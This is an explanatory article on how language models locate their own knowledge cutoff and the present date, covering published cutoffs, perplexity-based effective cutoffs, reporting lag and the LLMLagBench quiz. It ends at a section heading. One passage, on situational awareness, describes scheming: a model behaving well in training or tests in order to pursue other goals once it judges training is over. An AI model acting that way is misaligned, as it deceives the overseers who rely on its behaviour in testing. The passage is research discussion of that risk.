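# How well language models know their own knowledge cutoff and place in time

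## Knowledge cutoffs and what it means for a model to locate itself in time

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. The date on which that collection ends is usually called the model's knowledge cutoff. After gathering the text, the developer spends some months training the model and then releases it, and people use it for months or years. During that time the model learns nothing new unless someone gives it new text. Developers publish the cutoff to warn users which events the model cannot have read about. Researchers who test models as forecasters also rely on it, since a model should get no credit for predicting something it has already seen.

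People also ask models directly for their cutoffs, and the answers are often wrong, sometimes by more than a year. One reason is that "the cutoff" can refer to several dates. Another is that a model can't use a published date unless it can identify which model it is.

### How a model is made, and when

Pre-training comes first and uses most of the text. The developer has the model guess the next word across a huge body of web pages, books and code, and after each batch of guesses adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside the network) to improve the guesses. The result is a base model, which will continue any document but does not yet behave as an assistant. Many developers then continue training on a smaller, curated body of text, in a stage often called mid-training. This text can be more recent than most of the corpus.

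Post-training follows. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates written examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, people or programs score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. During deployment, the public uses the model, and its weights normally stay fixed.

These stages differ in what they can teach a model about itself. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) notes that pre-training text includes plenty of papers and code about language models, but that pre-training teaches a model to predict human documents, not to describe itself accurately. Reinforcement learning from human feedback does reward accurate self-description. The paper adds that it is unclear how much new knowledge a model picks up at that stage, partly because it involves so little data compared with pre-training.

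Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows how long a model can remain in use after its knowledge ends. Most of its training text dates from 2025 or earlier. Anthropic tested several snapshots of the model during training, according to its *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model. Anthropic released the model on February 17, 2026, and says on its *Claude Sonnet 4.6* page that it will not retire it before February 17, 2027. On the last guaranteed day, the model's reliable knowledge will have ended about eighteen months earlier, by Anthropic's estimate.

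The interval between a model's knowledge cutoff and its release varies from model to model. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026), a marketing blog's compilation from developers' documentation and other listings, puts it at about four months for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and about sixteen for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. It lists the same cutoff, the end of September 2024, for OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which came out three months apart. A marketing blog is not a strong source for any single figure, but the range is wide enough that assuming a six-month interval for every model would be badly wrong for some.

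A model can be asked three separate questions about time: where its data ends, when its developer trained it, and what the date is now. For Sonnet 4.6, the data ends somewhere between May 2025 and January 2026, depending on which page one trusts. Training continued past the end of most of the data, until shortly before the release in February 2026. The present date is the day the user sends a prompt. The end of the data and the training period are fixed once training finishes, so a developer could in principle teach a model both. The present date changes every day, so a developer can't train it into the weights, and a model with no other information has to estimate it.

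Models often have information beyond what is in their weights. The system prompt, which is text that a developer or operator places before the conversation, can tell them their cutoff and the current date. Anthropic's *System Prompts* page shows that in the Claude apps this text gives Sonnet 4.6 its name, its reliable cutoff and the current date. Anthropic's updates to the prompt do not apply to the API, the channel through which other companies build on the model. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), a study of how the date in the prompt affects test scores, describes a similar arrangement in five families of open-weight models. The template for Meta's Llama models, for instance, prints a cutoff of December 2023 directly above the current date. When the prompt contains the answer, a correct response shows that the model can read its prompt, but it is not evidence about what the weights contain.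 Any test of temporal self-location (a model's estimate of its own cutoff, its training period and the present date) therefore has to remove the prompt or control what is in it.

### Stated, effective and self-reported cutoffs

A model's knowledge cutoff can refer to three different dates. The stated cutoff is the date a developer publishes as the end of the model's training data or of its reliable knowledge. The effective cutoff is the date after which external tests show that the model's knowledge of a given kind of material drops off. This date can vary by material, so a model's knowledge of election results and its knowledge of software releases may end in different months. The self-reported cutoff is the date the model gives when asked.

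*LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark that looks for the dates at which a model's knowledge breaks off, compares stated, self-reported and measured cutoffs. For Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, the stated cutoff is January 2025 and the self-reported one is April 2024, while the benchmark finds breaks in February 2023 and December 2024. The gap between stated and self-reported cutoffs is larger for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose self-reported cutoff of September 2022 is 19 months before its stated cutoff of April 2024.

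A model may also have no stated cutoff. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek has not stated one for DeepSeek-V3.2, according to *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026). The model still has an effective cutoff and will answer if asked what its cutoff is.

Outsiders can always fall back on a model's release date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) calls it a strict upper bound on the cutoff, since most developers don't change a model's weights after release, though a later edit to the system prompt can still add newer facts. The same paper warns against treating the stated cutoff as a guarantee. Developers don't intend it to separate training material from test questions, and a model's knowledge can extend a few months past it.

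### The three dates of Claude Sonnet 4.6

Anthropic's *Models overview* gives two cutoffs for its models. The "reliable knowledge cutoff" is the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", and the "training data cutoff" marks the broader range of the data. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these are January and July 2025, respectively. For Claude Opus 4.7, both are January 2026. The distinction is sensible because people keep writing about a month long after it ends, so a model whose data stops in July will have seen only a small part of what is eventually written about June.

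For Sonnet 4.6, the documentation gives August 2025 as the reliable cutoff and January 2026 as the training data cutoff. The documentation already listed the August date on release day, when the programmer Simon Willison copied it into his blog (Willison, 2026, in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6*). The system prompt in the apps also gives the cutoff as "the beginning of August 2025".

Anthropic's customer help page, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, lists August as the training data cutoff for Sonnet 4.6, whereas the documentation lists January 2026. The two sources agree on the training data cutoffs for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so somebody seems to have entered Sonnet 4.6's reliable knowledge cutoff on the help page by mistake.

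The May 2025 date is harder to explain. Anthropic's system card lists the training data as public internet text "up to May 2025" plus data from third parties, paid labelers, users who opted in and Anthropic itself. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a collection of model summaries, gives May 2025 as the model's knowledge cutoff (Anthropic, 2026) and explains it with the same phrase, "most extensive and reliable", that the documentation uses for August.

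All three might be right if the public web text stops in May and the other kinds of data run on to January. Data from January 2026, a month before release, more likely entered in post-training than in pre-training, which takes too long to fit into the time left. But then it would be odd for the model's knowledge to be reliable through August, three months after the web text ended. Anthropic's worked example also counts against this explanation, because it describes Sonnet 4.5's training data cutoff as the date of *publicly available* information.

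A clerical error seems more likely. The hub's entry for Sonnet 4.6 repeats much of its entry for Opus 4.6 word for word, and May 2025 is the correct reliable cutoff for Opus 4.6, so someone may have copied the date along with the text. A similar mismatch had appeared in June 2025, when the hub gave March 2025 as the date through which the Claude 4 models were most reliable (Anthropic (2025)), whereas the documentation gives January for reliable knowledge and March for the end of the training data.

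Anthropic publishes more about its cutoffs than most developers do, but its pages support May 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 as answers for Sonnet 4.6, a range of eight months. If a model's self-reported cutoff appears to be off by a few months, the error may therefore be in the published date used to grade it.

### Knowing a fact and knowing that it is about you

Even if the answer key were perfect, a model could have the right date stored and still be unable to use it, for a reason that philosophers worked out in the 1970s.

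In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack who was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap, and eventually he realized that he was the shopper. He had already believed, correctly, that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. But as Sider points out in *Perry on the Essential Indexical*, his beliefs must have changed, because he stopped following the trail. He had gained the belief he would express as "*I* am making a mess". A better description of the shopper could not replace that belief. If he had forgotten that he was John Perry, he could believe that John Perry was making a mess and still keep following the trail.

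Perry calls beliefs about where one is, when it is, and who one is "locating beliefs," as described in *Perry*, a teaching handout (Cohen, 2008). In the example for time, a professor knows that the department meeting starts at noon, but at noon he is still sitting in his office. He gets up only when he realizes that the meeting starts *now*, and no fact about noon could have made him get up without that realization.

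Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, described an extreme case of this, in which two gods know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each knows what both gods do but not which one he is. Lewis concluded that a belief about who one is does more than describe the world, because it places the believer within it as a particular individual at a particular time.

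Another of Perry's cases may be the closest to a language model's situation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Self-Locating Beliefs* retells it, an amnesiac named Rudolf Lingens is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of Rudolf Lingens and a detailed account of the library, but he still does not know who or where he is. Some philosophers deny that this is a special kind of ignorance, and Perry was still defending his view four decades later in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022). Whichever side is right, a missing locating belief changes what someone does, and this carries over to models.

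GPT-5 has a reported knowledge cutoff of September 2024. A model can learn this as a fact about GPT-5, but to answer "where does your data end?" it must also identify itself as GPT-5. Pre-training text is a poor place to learn this, because GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and almost everything written about its cutoff is newer than its own data. The models that did learn the cutoff from the web are mostly later ones, for which September 2024 is the wrong answer. Even a model that correctly identifies itself and its cutoff can't determine the current date from those facts alone, since it could be answering in the week of its release or two years later.

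A model that states its own name does not necessarily have self-locating knowledge. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that training leads models to produce sentences like "I'm GPT-4", which may be only memorized replies to a certain kind of question. The test would be whether the model uses the information in other contexts. For example, a model that understands its cutoff should become less certain about who holds an office the further the present date is past that cutoff, even when no one has mentioned cutoffs. Carlsmith still expects certain kinds of advanced systems to develop fairly complete self-locating knowledge unless developers actively work against it.

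Researchers call the wider ability situational awareness: a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, and its ability to use that knowledge. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which takes the term from Ajeya Cotra, emphasizes the ability to identify which abstract knowledge applies to the model itself and act on it. Under Berglund and colleagues' stricter definition, a model must know in technical detail how developers build, test and deploy models like it, recognize which of those stages it is in, and know both things *as facts about itself*. They illustrate the last condition with a Brad Pitt who has amnesia. He reads that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine but doesn't look for it, because he doesn't know that he is Brad Pitt.

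They also tested whether a model would act on a description it had read in training. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. They then asked it how Pangolin would reply to an ordinary question. The model failed when trained on the bare descriptions, but began to answer in German when trained on about 300 paraphrases of each, though it had seen no example of Pangolin doing so. It succeeded only partly when the prompt named just the company behind the chatbot. So a description in the training text can change how a model behaves. But the prompt always identified the chatbot, by name or by maker, so the model never had to work out for itself that it was Pangolin.

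Researchers who study scheming care about this kind of self-knowledge because a schemer would need it. Scheming means behaving well in training or tests in order to pursue other goals later, and a model can hardly plan to do that without some idea that it is in training, what the training rewards, and how deployment will differ. Most of that knowledge is hard to measure. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* reports that early attempts to quiz models on their architecture and training details gave inconclusive results. An outsider can, however, check a model's stated cutoff against a known answer, which is itself precise only to within a few months. Today's date is also relevant because it bears directly on whether training is over. Getting both right doesn't show that a model is a schemer, or how much else it knows about its training.

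## Why knowledge ends earlier than the stated cutoff: evidence from the training text

A developer can report the end of its training data correctly and still give users the wrong idea of how current the model's knowledge is. Data that runs to January 2026 may include little about late 2025 and many copies of pages from 2019. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) traces this problem in models whose training text anyone can download, and defines the effective cutoff to measure it. The paper's motivating example is a person who asks for tax advice from a model with a stated cutoff of 2023, unaware that the model's knowledge of the tax code ends in 2022.

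### Finding the version a model knows best

Cheng and colleagues define a model's effective cutoff for a resource, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version of that resource that matches the model most closely. They find it by measuring perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text badly. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. If the i-th of n tokens gets probability p_i, then

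perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p_i)

A model that gave each token in a text a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10 on that text. Text that resembles what the model saw often in training gets higher probabilities, and so a lower perplexity.

The researchers collected monthly versions of 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version. For each month, they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the measurements and averaged the rest. Raw perplexities aren't comparable between unrelated models, so they rescaled each model's monthly averages to run from 0 to 1. The month with the lowest value is the effective cutoff. Often the values stay near their lowest for several months, with no sharp dip, and the researchers advise reading the result as a range of dates.

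News articles needed a different method because newspapers seldom revise old articles. The team collected 500 *New York Times* articles for each month from January 2016 to July 2020 and looked for the point where perplexity starts to rise.

To explain the curves, they also searched nearly four trillion tokens of training text for copies of the Wikipedia articles. For each article, they retrieved the ten most similar documents. They kept a document if changing at most a fifth of its characters would turn it into one of the monthly versions, and assigned it to the month whose version it matched most closely. This gave them a count of copies from each month to compare with the perplexity curve.

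### The size of the gaps

The method works well when one version dominates the training text. Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, three early open models, were trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text that includes a Wikipedia snapshot from March 2020. All three models predict the March 2020 versions best. Their perplexity on the news articles rises from early 2020, when the Pile's web pages end.

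Newer models gave stranger results. RedPajama's training text includes a complete Wikipedia snapshot from March 2023, but the model best predicts the mid-2019 versions of the articles. Falcon-RW was trained on web pages collected up to February 2023, but its best match is around January 2020. Meta's first LLaMA model matches a date within the 2017–2020 range of its web data. OLMo, from the nonprofit laboratory Ai2, has the latest effective cutoff of the models trained on this kind of web data, but that cutoff is still years before the data ends.

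van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, repeated the Wikipedia measurement on five more recent models and set the results beside the original ones. Some of the gaps are larger than any in the 2024 study.

| Model | End of training data | Wikipedia version predicted best | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 6 |
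| OLMo-7B | February or March 2023 | February or March 2020 | 36 |
| Falcon-RW-7B | January or February 2023 | January 2020 | 36–37 |
| RedPajama-7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | December 2023 | November 2020 | 37 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 55 |
| OLMo2-7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 63 |

Pythia's six-month gap comes from the choice of end date, and it disappears when measured against the Wikipedia snapshot in Pythia's own data. The Llama 3.2 rows are more troubling for the method. Cheng and colleagues found that models of very different sizes, from the same family and with the same data, reach their minimum at the same date. In the replication, two small Llama models with the same cutoff reach their minimums eighteen months apart.

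### Old pages in new crawls

Most training text comes from the web, and much of that comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that has been collecting web pages since the late 2000s. It publishes a new batch, called a dump or crawl, every month or so. Each crawl collects whatever is online at the time, so a developer who adds the January 2023 crawl also adds much older text, including pages unchanged for a decade and other sites' copies of old Wikipedia articles.

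Cheng and colleagues found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents they identified across RedPajama are versions from before 2023, even though the training set includes the full March 2023 snapshot. The most common versions date from around mid-2019, and the model's perplexity is also lowest on versions from that time.

An earlier study, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), had found the same pattern beyond Wikipedia, in C4, a collection of web text from a single crawl in April 2019. The researchers took a million random addresses from C4 and looked up when the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages, first recorded each one. They estimated that 92% of the pages dated from 2011 to 2019, and that a smaller number were ten to twenty years old when they were collected. The estimate is rough because the Internet Archive had recorded only about 65% of the addresses and sometimes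 finds a page many months after it goes up.

Researchers have to use such proxies because web pages rarely carry a usable date. A web server can report when a page last changed, but Thompson (2024), in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, found that only about 17% of responses include this information. Even then, the date is usually when the crawler visited the page rather than when the text was written. Among dated pages from two days of the September 2023 crawl, 70% of the "last modified" times fell within three seconds of the crawler's arrival, because the server had assembled the page on request. Dates in the training collections are no more reliable. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that most documents in C4, RedPajama and similar collections carry the date they entered the source dataset. A developer who sorts such a collection by its timestamps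 would therefore think it much newer than it is.

The problem persists in current crawls. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026) reports that about a third of that crawl's pages, 0.7 billion of 2.14 billion, came from addresses Common Crawl had never visited. *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026) gives a share of 23%, or 479 million of 2.10 billion. These shares are only a loose guide to how much of the text is new, because a previously visited address may hold a front page that changes hourly, and a new address may hold a copy of something from 2012.

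A training experiment shows more directly what new crawls teach. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained six open models further on educational web pages crawled after each model's cutoff, and tested them before and after on questions generated from daily news. Scores on events after the cutoff rose for five of the six models, but scores on events before the cutoff also rose for five of the six. On true-or-false questions, OLMo2-7B gained 16.7 percentage points on the older events and 12.2 on the newer ones, although on multiple-choice questions it gained more on the newer events (5.8 points against 2.0).

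The researchers attribute the improvement on old events mainly to old pages in the new crawls, and they estimate that 30–40% of the addresses in those crawls were new. The extra training also evidently made the models somewhat better at this kind of question in general, which may explain some of the gain. Five of the six models improved even on questions about events after the last crawl ended, where no page in the new text could have reported the answer.

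### Copies that deduplication misses

Developers run software to remove text that repeats across the web, but Cheng and colleagues found that this deduplication failed in all three of the large web collections they examined. If it worked perfectly, a model would see each article once, and the old copies would do little harm.

Falcon-RW's data excludes every page from Wikipedia's own site, because its developers planned to add a clean copy later, but copies on other sites remain. For example, the data includes two versions of the article on the Qing dynasty, and the excerpts from them differ only in their citation numbers. C4's deduplication kept only one copy of any repeated three-sentence passage, but two copies of the article on Natalie Portman remain, with line breaks in different places. RedPajama's web text contains ten identical copies of the article on Adam Sandler, even after paragraph-level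 deduplication.

Repeats like these bias a model toward older text because old versions have had longer to spread. Wikipedia's text from 2019 has been copied, quoted and crawled for years, while the version in a fresh snapshot usually appears only once.

The best evidence that copies cause the gap comes from comparing two versions of EleutherAI's Pythia, one trained on the ordinary Pile and one on a deduplicated Pile. The ordinary Pile deliberately repeats its March 2020 Wikipedia snapshot three times, and deduplication removes the extra copies. The ordinary Pythia has a sharp minimum at March 2020. In the deduplicated version, that minimum disappears and the effective cutoff moves earlier, toward the dates of the Wikipedia text scattered through the Pile's web pages. The snapshot is still in the data, but the model read it fewer times. This suggests remedying the gap by repeating the newest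 version of a resource until it outweighs the old ones.

Some datasets keep duplicates on purpose. FineWeb, a large open collection built from 96 crawls, removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. Öncel and colleagues recount that its developers tried removing duplicates across all the crawls and got worse models, because the remaining text included more advertising and incoherent lists of keywords. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) also removes duplicates only within each month, because comparing pages across months may discard an updated page as a near-copy if only a few key facts have changed. Losing those updates can make a model's knowledge older.

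This policy can strongly favor old text. Suppose a crawler revisits every page every month, and a developer combines 24 monthly crawls, removing duplicates only within each one. A page written before the first crawl appears 24 times, one written a year before the end appears 12 times, and one from the last month appears once. Real crawlers revisit only some pages, so the actual imbalance is smaller.

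### Reporting lag

Even a collection with no duplicates or outdated pages would contain less text about its final months than about earlier ones, because only news reports appear immediately after an event. Analyses, encyclopedia entries, court rulings, textbooks and passing mentions in articles on other subjects follow over months and years.

Let N be the amount of text that people will eventually write about the events of a typical month, and let F(a) be the share of it that exists a months later. F starts near zero and rises toward one. If a collection ends at time T, then the text it holds about month t is

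N × F(T − t)

For a month long past, F is close to one and the collection holds nearly everything. For a recent month it holds a fraction.

How far back the thinning reaches depends on the shape of F. Suppose, for illustration, that F(a) = 1 − exp(−a/12). Then the collection holds 8% of the eventual text about a month that ended one month before the cutoff, 39% at six months, 63% at a year and 86% at two years. Coverage is at half its normal level at a = 12 × ln 2, or 8.3 months before the cutoff, so data that ends in January 2026 would seem to thin out in May 2025.

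The match with the Transparency Hub's date for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is not evidence for the formula, because the 12 in it is an assumption. A value of 3 would put the halfway point about two months before the end, and a value of 24 would put it nearly seventeen months before.

The formula also explains why one model can have different effective cutoffs for different subjects. Suppose a model needs k mentions of an event to learn it. It will learn the event if N × F(a) is at least k, which under the same assumed curve means that the event happened at least −12 × ln(1 − k/N) months before the data ends. If k is 100, an election that eventually gets 1,000 mentions must happen at least 1.3 months before the data ends, and a software release that eventually gets 200 must happen at least 8.3 months before. The model would never learn about a local ruling that only ever gets 80 mentions. Its knowledge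 of elections would seem to extend almost to the end of the data, while its knowledge of software would seem to stop about eight months before the end.

Reporting lag and repeated crawls make each other worse, and together they can turn a lag of months into a gap of years. In the invented collection of 24 monthly crawls, the amount of text about a given month is the sum of N × F over every crawl made since. With the assumed F, coverage is at half its normal level about 22 months before the end of the collection, compared with 8.3 months for a collection without repeats. This example is an extreme case.

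Measurements of the real F are hard to find. The closest is an experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained models on one monthly crawl after another from May 2013 to July 2024. They tested the models on the proper nouns in Wikipedia passages, sorted by month. Performance on a month's passages often peaked years after the model had trained on that month's crawl, even when the researchers mixed in no older text. Later crawls evidently kept supplying facts about the earlier month. The delay is not a direct measure of reporting lag, because a model that keeps training also gets better in general, and Common Crawl may be slow to pick up changed Wikipedia pages.

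The same experiment suggests that F differs a lot between subjects. Crawls from before February 2016 were the most useful for mathematics questions from StackExchange. Older crawls were harmful for the programming forum Stack Overflow and for the documentation of PyTorch, a software library released in 2016.

Two older studies measured how quickly Wikipedia responds to the news. *Approaches for Enriching and Improving Textual Knowledge Bases* (2018) found that most Wikipedia pages about events fell into the class with the shortest delay after the first news report. *How much is Wikipedia Lagging Behind News?* (2017) found that 12% of the people, organizations and other entities mentioned on event pages got their own pages only after the event page existed. Both studies measure when a page first appears, whereas F depends on how much text follows. None of this work gives a value to replace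 the assumed 12 months.

Developers' own figures suggest shorter lags, at least by the developers' own standards. *The next generation of Claude Models*, a 2025 overview from Anthropic, gives both a reliable cutoff and an end date for the training data for five models, and the reliable cutoff comes one to six months earlier. Anthropic's later overview gives a gap of five months for Claude Haiku 4.5 and none for Claude Opus 4.7. Reporting lag alone cannot produce a gap of zero. Anthropic may have given recent text extra weight in Opus 4.7's training, much as the Pile's makers did with their Wikipedia snapshot, or it may have changed what it counts as reliable.

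### Later training stages, synthetic text and rare facts

The last text added to a model is often a small amount used for a special purpose. NVIDIA is unusual in dating this text separately. The model card for its largest open model, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B A55B* (2026), lists a cutoff of September 2025 for the pre-training data and May 2026 for the post-training data. A smaller Nemotron model that NVIDIA (2026) released in August has the same two dates. If a listing gave only the later date, it would be correct for the newest data, but a user who relied on it would overestimate how recent the model's general knowledge is by up to eight months, because that knowledge comes mostly from pre-training.

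Late training stages can also make a model's knowledge more recent. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted which verb tenses accompany each year in samples of OLMo2's general web text and of the curated text used later in training. The year at which the text shifts from "was" to "is" or "will" roughly indicates the writers' present. The two counting methods put that year at 2017 or 2020 for the web text, and at 2023 or 2024 for the curated text. A model can therefore get most of its text from one period and the last text it trains on from another, which may be why one model shows several partial cutoffs on the quizzes in *LLMLagBench*.

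Developers now also train models on text that other models wrote. In principle, this should make the newly trained models' knowledge older. A model whose data ends in 2024 can produce millions of new pages in 2026, and those pages will describe the world of 2024 unless someone supplies the model with newer sources. Developers disclose so little about this practice that it is difficult to tell how much it matters. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, an assessment of the training-data summary that Anthropic published for that model, notes that the summary does not list the models that generated synthetic data. Common Crawl is the only individual dataset that the summary describes.

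The web itself may also have changed. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024), which introduced the daily news questions used by Öncel and colleagues, found that accuracy began to fall faster around September 2021 for every model tested, whatever its cutoff. The researchers suggest that many standard training collections contain more text from before that date than after it, and they note that more websites have blocked crawlers since the release of ChatGPT. They tested neither explanation. ChatGPT came out more than a year after September 2021, but blocking could still matter if it kept crawlers from collecting what people later wrote about 2021 and 2022.

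Finally, a model can fail to learn a fact that is in its training data. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research showing that how well a model memorizes a document depends partly on how often the document appears, so a model may not learn about an event mentioned only three times. Models also differ in how readily they learn from new text. In the experiment by Öncel and colleagues, OLMo2-7B and Gemma 3 1B learned the most from the new crawls. Most of the Llama models gained less, and the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, got slightly worse. The researchers link this to how heavily developers had already trained each model for its size, but the model families also differ in other ways, and Llama 3.1 8B does not fit the pattern.

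### What perplexity can and cannot show

Measuring perplexity doesn't require the model to follow instructions or report its knowledge honestly, so the method works on base models that haven't been trained to answer questions. It also doesn't require access to the training data, and it needs fairly little text. Cheng and colleagues got consistent dates from as few as 100 articles, and the curves became unreliable only at 50.

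However, this method finds the version of a text that the model predicts best, which need not be the last version it learned from. RedPajama was trained on all of Wikipedia as of March 2023, but it best predicts the versions from mid-2019. This shows that older wording outweighs newer wording in its training, though the model may still know plenty about 2021. The method is therefore a poor way to find where the data ends. Across 13 models, van Adrichem and colleagues found that it missed the end of the data by 2.71 years on average. It is more useful for finding which year's Wikipedia a model is likely to repeat.

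Perplexity also depends on everything in a text, including phrasing, layout and citation numbers, so it changes when editors tidy the opening of an article without adding any facts. To reduce this problem, Li and colleagues scored only proper nouns in their Wikipedia test, since a new name is more likely to reflect a new fact. On this test, models trained without any older text retained earlier knowledge much better than they seemed to when the researchers scored every token of ordinary web pages.

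Rescaling every model's curve to run from 0 to 1 also hides how much its perplexity varies. A curve looks equally deep whether perplexity differs by one percent between the best and worst months or by half. If the difference is small, a slightly different set of articles could easily move the minimum by a year or more, which might explain the eighteen-month gap between the two small Llama models.

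Confirming an effective cutoff requires the training text as well as the model. The 2024 study also tried the method on Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, which have public weights but no public training data. Llama 2 and Mistral had effective cutoffs well before their release, and Gemma's was later than theirs, at roughly 2021. In Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), an interview-based article about the study, Marone says the team could not verify those findings as it could for OLMo.

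Researchers can't run the test on many commercial models because it requires the probability the model gave to each token of a text someone else wrote, and a chat window returns only the model's own words. To find out where such a model's knowledge ends, an outsider has to ask it about events with known dates.

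## Locating the cutoff with questions about dated events

On November 20, 2022, Disney announced that Bob Iger was returning as its chief executive. Hardly anyone could have predicted the date, so a model that can give it has almost certainly learned from text written afterwards. A researcher can ask a model hundreds of questions about such events and sort the answers by event date. Accuracy should fall where the model's knowledge ends.

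### Building and grading the quiz

*LLMLagBench*, from the University of Lodz in Poland, started with about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025. The researchers grouped the items by story and chose stories that ten outlets, on average, had covered. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, then drafted about 8,400 questions with answers. Many of these were useless for finding a cutoff. Some could be answered from a calendar, such as when Cinco de Mayo fell in 2021. Others were about older events, such as a question from April 2022 about the winner of the 2021 Grand National. The researchers checked every question by hand and kept 1,713, or about seven a week. They don't publish the questions because future models might train on them.

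About half the questions come from two British news sites, the *Independent* and the *Daily Mail*, and the rest from nine other British and American outlets. The quiz therefore measures the effective cutoff for English-language news.

The researchers prompt the model to give a short answer, avoid speculation and write "I don't know" if it doesn't know. DeepSeek-V3 compares each answer with the reference answer and gives it 0 for no overlap, 1 for partial overlap or 2 for a full match. To check this grader, two people scored answers to 500 of the questions. Their agreement with it, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81 and 0.83. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, so these are good figures. They may be slightly too high, since the researchers adjusted the grader's settings to maximize them.

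### Finding the drop

Scores vary a lot from question to question, and the drop isn't always easy to see. The researchers locate it with PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), an algorithm that divides a series into periods with different averages. For a given division, it adds up the distance, typically squared, between each score and the average for its period, then adds a fixed penalty for every boundary, or changepoint. It picks the division with the lowest total. Without the penalty, the best division would put each question in its own period.

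Suppose a model's scores on eight questions, in date order, are 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0, and the penalty is 1 per changepoint. If the scores are treated as a single period, they average 1 and the squared distances from that average add up to 6. A changepoint after the fourth question creates two periods, with averages of 1.75 and 0.25. The squared distances now add up to 1.5, and the penalty brings the total to 2.5. A second changepoint can reduce that sum of squared distances only to 1.25, but it raises the penalties to 2, so the total is 3.25. PELT would therefore report one changepoint.

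With 1,713 questions there are far too many divisions to try them all. PELT instead goes through the questions in order and finds the lowest total for the first t questions, F(t), from the totals it has already found for shorter lists:

F(t) = min over s < t of [F(s) + C(s+1, t) + β]

Here s is the position of the last changepoint, C(s+1, t) is the sum of squared distances for the questions after it, and β is the penalty. If F(s) + C(s+1, t) is larger than F(t), then s can't be the best last changepoint for any longer list, so the algorithm discards it. This pruning makes the search fast without changing the result.

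PELT always fits a series with flat steps, even when the scores decline gradually. For example, GPT-5 has a stated cutoff at the end of September 2024. On the public leaderboard for *LLMLagBench*, which includes models released after the paper, it averages 1.86 on events from May 2024, 1.46 in June, 0.91 in July, 0.89 in August, 0.51 in September, 0.36 in October, 0.29 in November and 0.03 in December. PELT places changepoints in June and October, but the monthly scores look like a single slope. Reporting lag alone could produce such a slope. The October and November scores also suggest that GPT-5 has a little knowledge of the weeks after its stated cutoff.

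### Detected and stated cutoffs

The paper tested 35 models. The table shows nine of them, with the stated cutoffs as the paper gives them.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Detected changepoints | Average score before the first | Refusals after the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 1.67 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 1.25 | 95% |
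| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | March 2024, June 2024 | 1.25 | 99% |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 | 0.72 | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 | 1.44 | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 | 1.41 | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | March 2023 | 0.56 | 81% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 1.11 | 46% |
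| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | January 2024 | 0.36 | 13% |

xAI's Grok-4 shows the clearest cutoff. It scores well on events from early 2021 until late 2024. Its two changepoints, six weeks apart, mark the start and end of a single decline in its scores, as its refusal rate rises from 6.5% to 77.0%. The decline starts in the month of xAI's stated cutoff.

Claude Sonnet 4's scores have two changepoints. The average is 1.25 before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The second drop comes a month before the model's stated cutoff.

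The gap is much larger for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Its average score falls from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, ten months before its stated cutoff. The two large Llama models lose most of their remaining knowledge in the same month, three months before their stated cutoff. The exact month is not very reliable, because the leaderboard has since moved the drop for gpt-oss-120b to August 2023 and the drop for the smaller gpt-oss-20b from July to September.

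### Why so many models drop in February 2023

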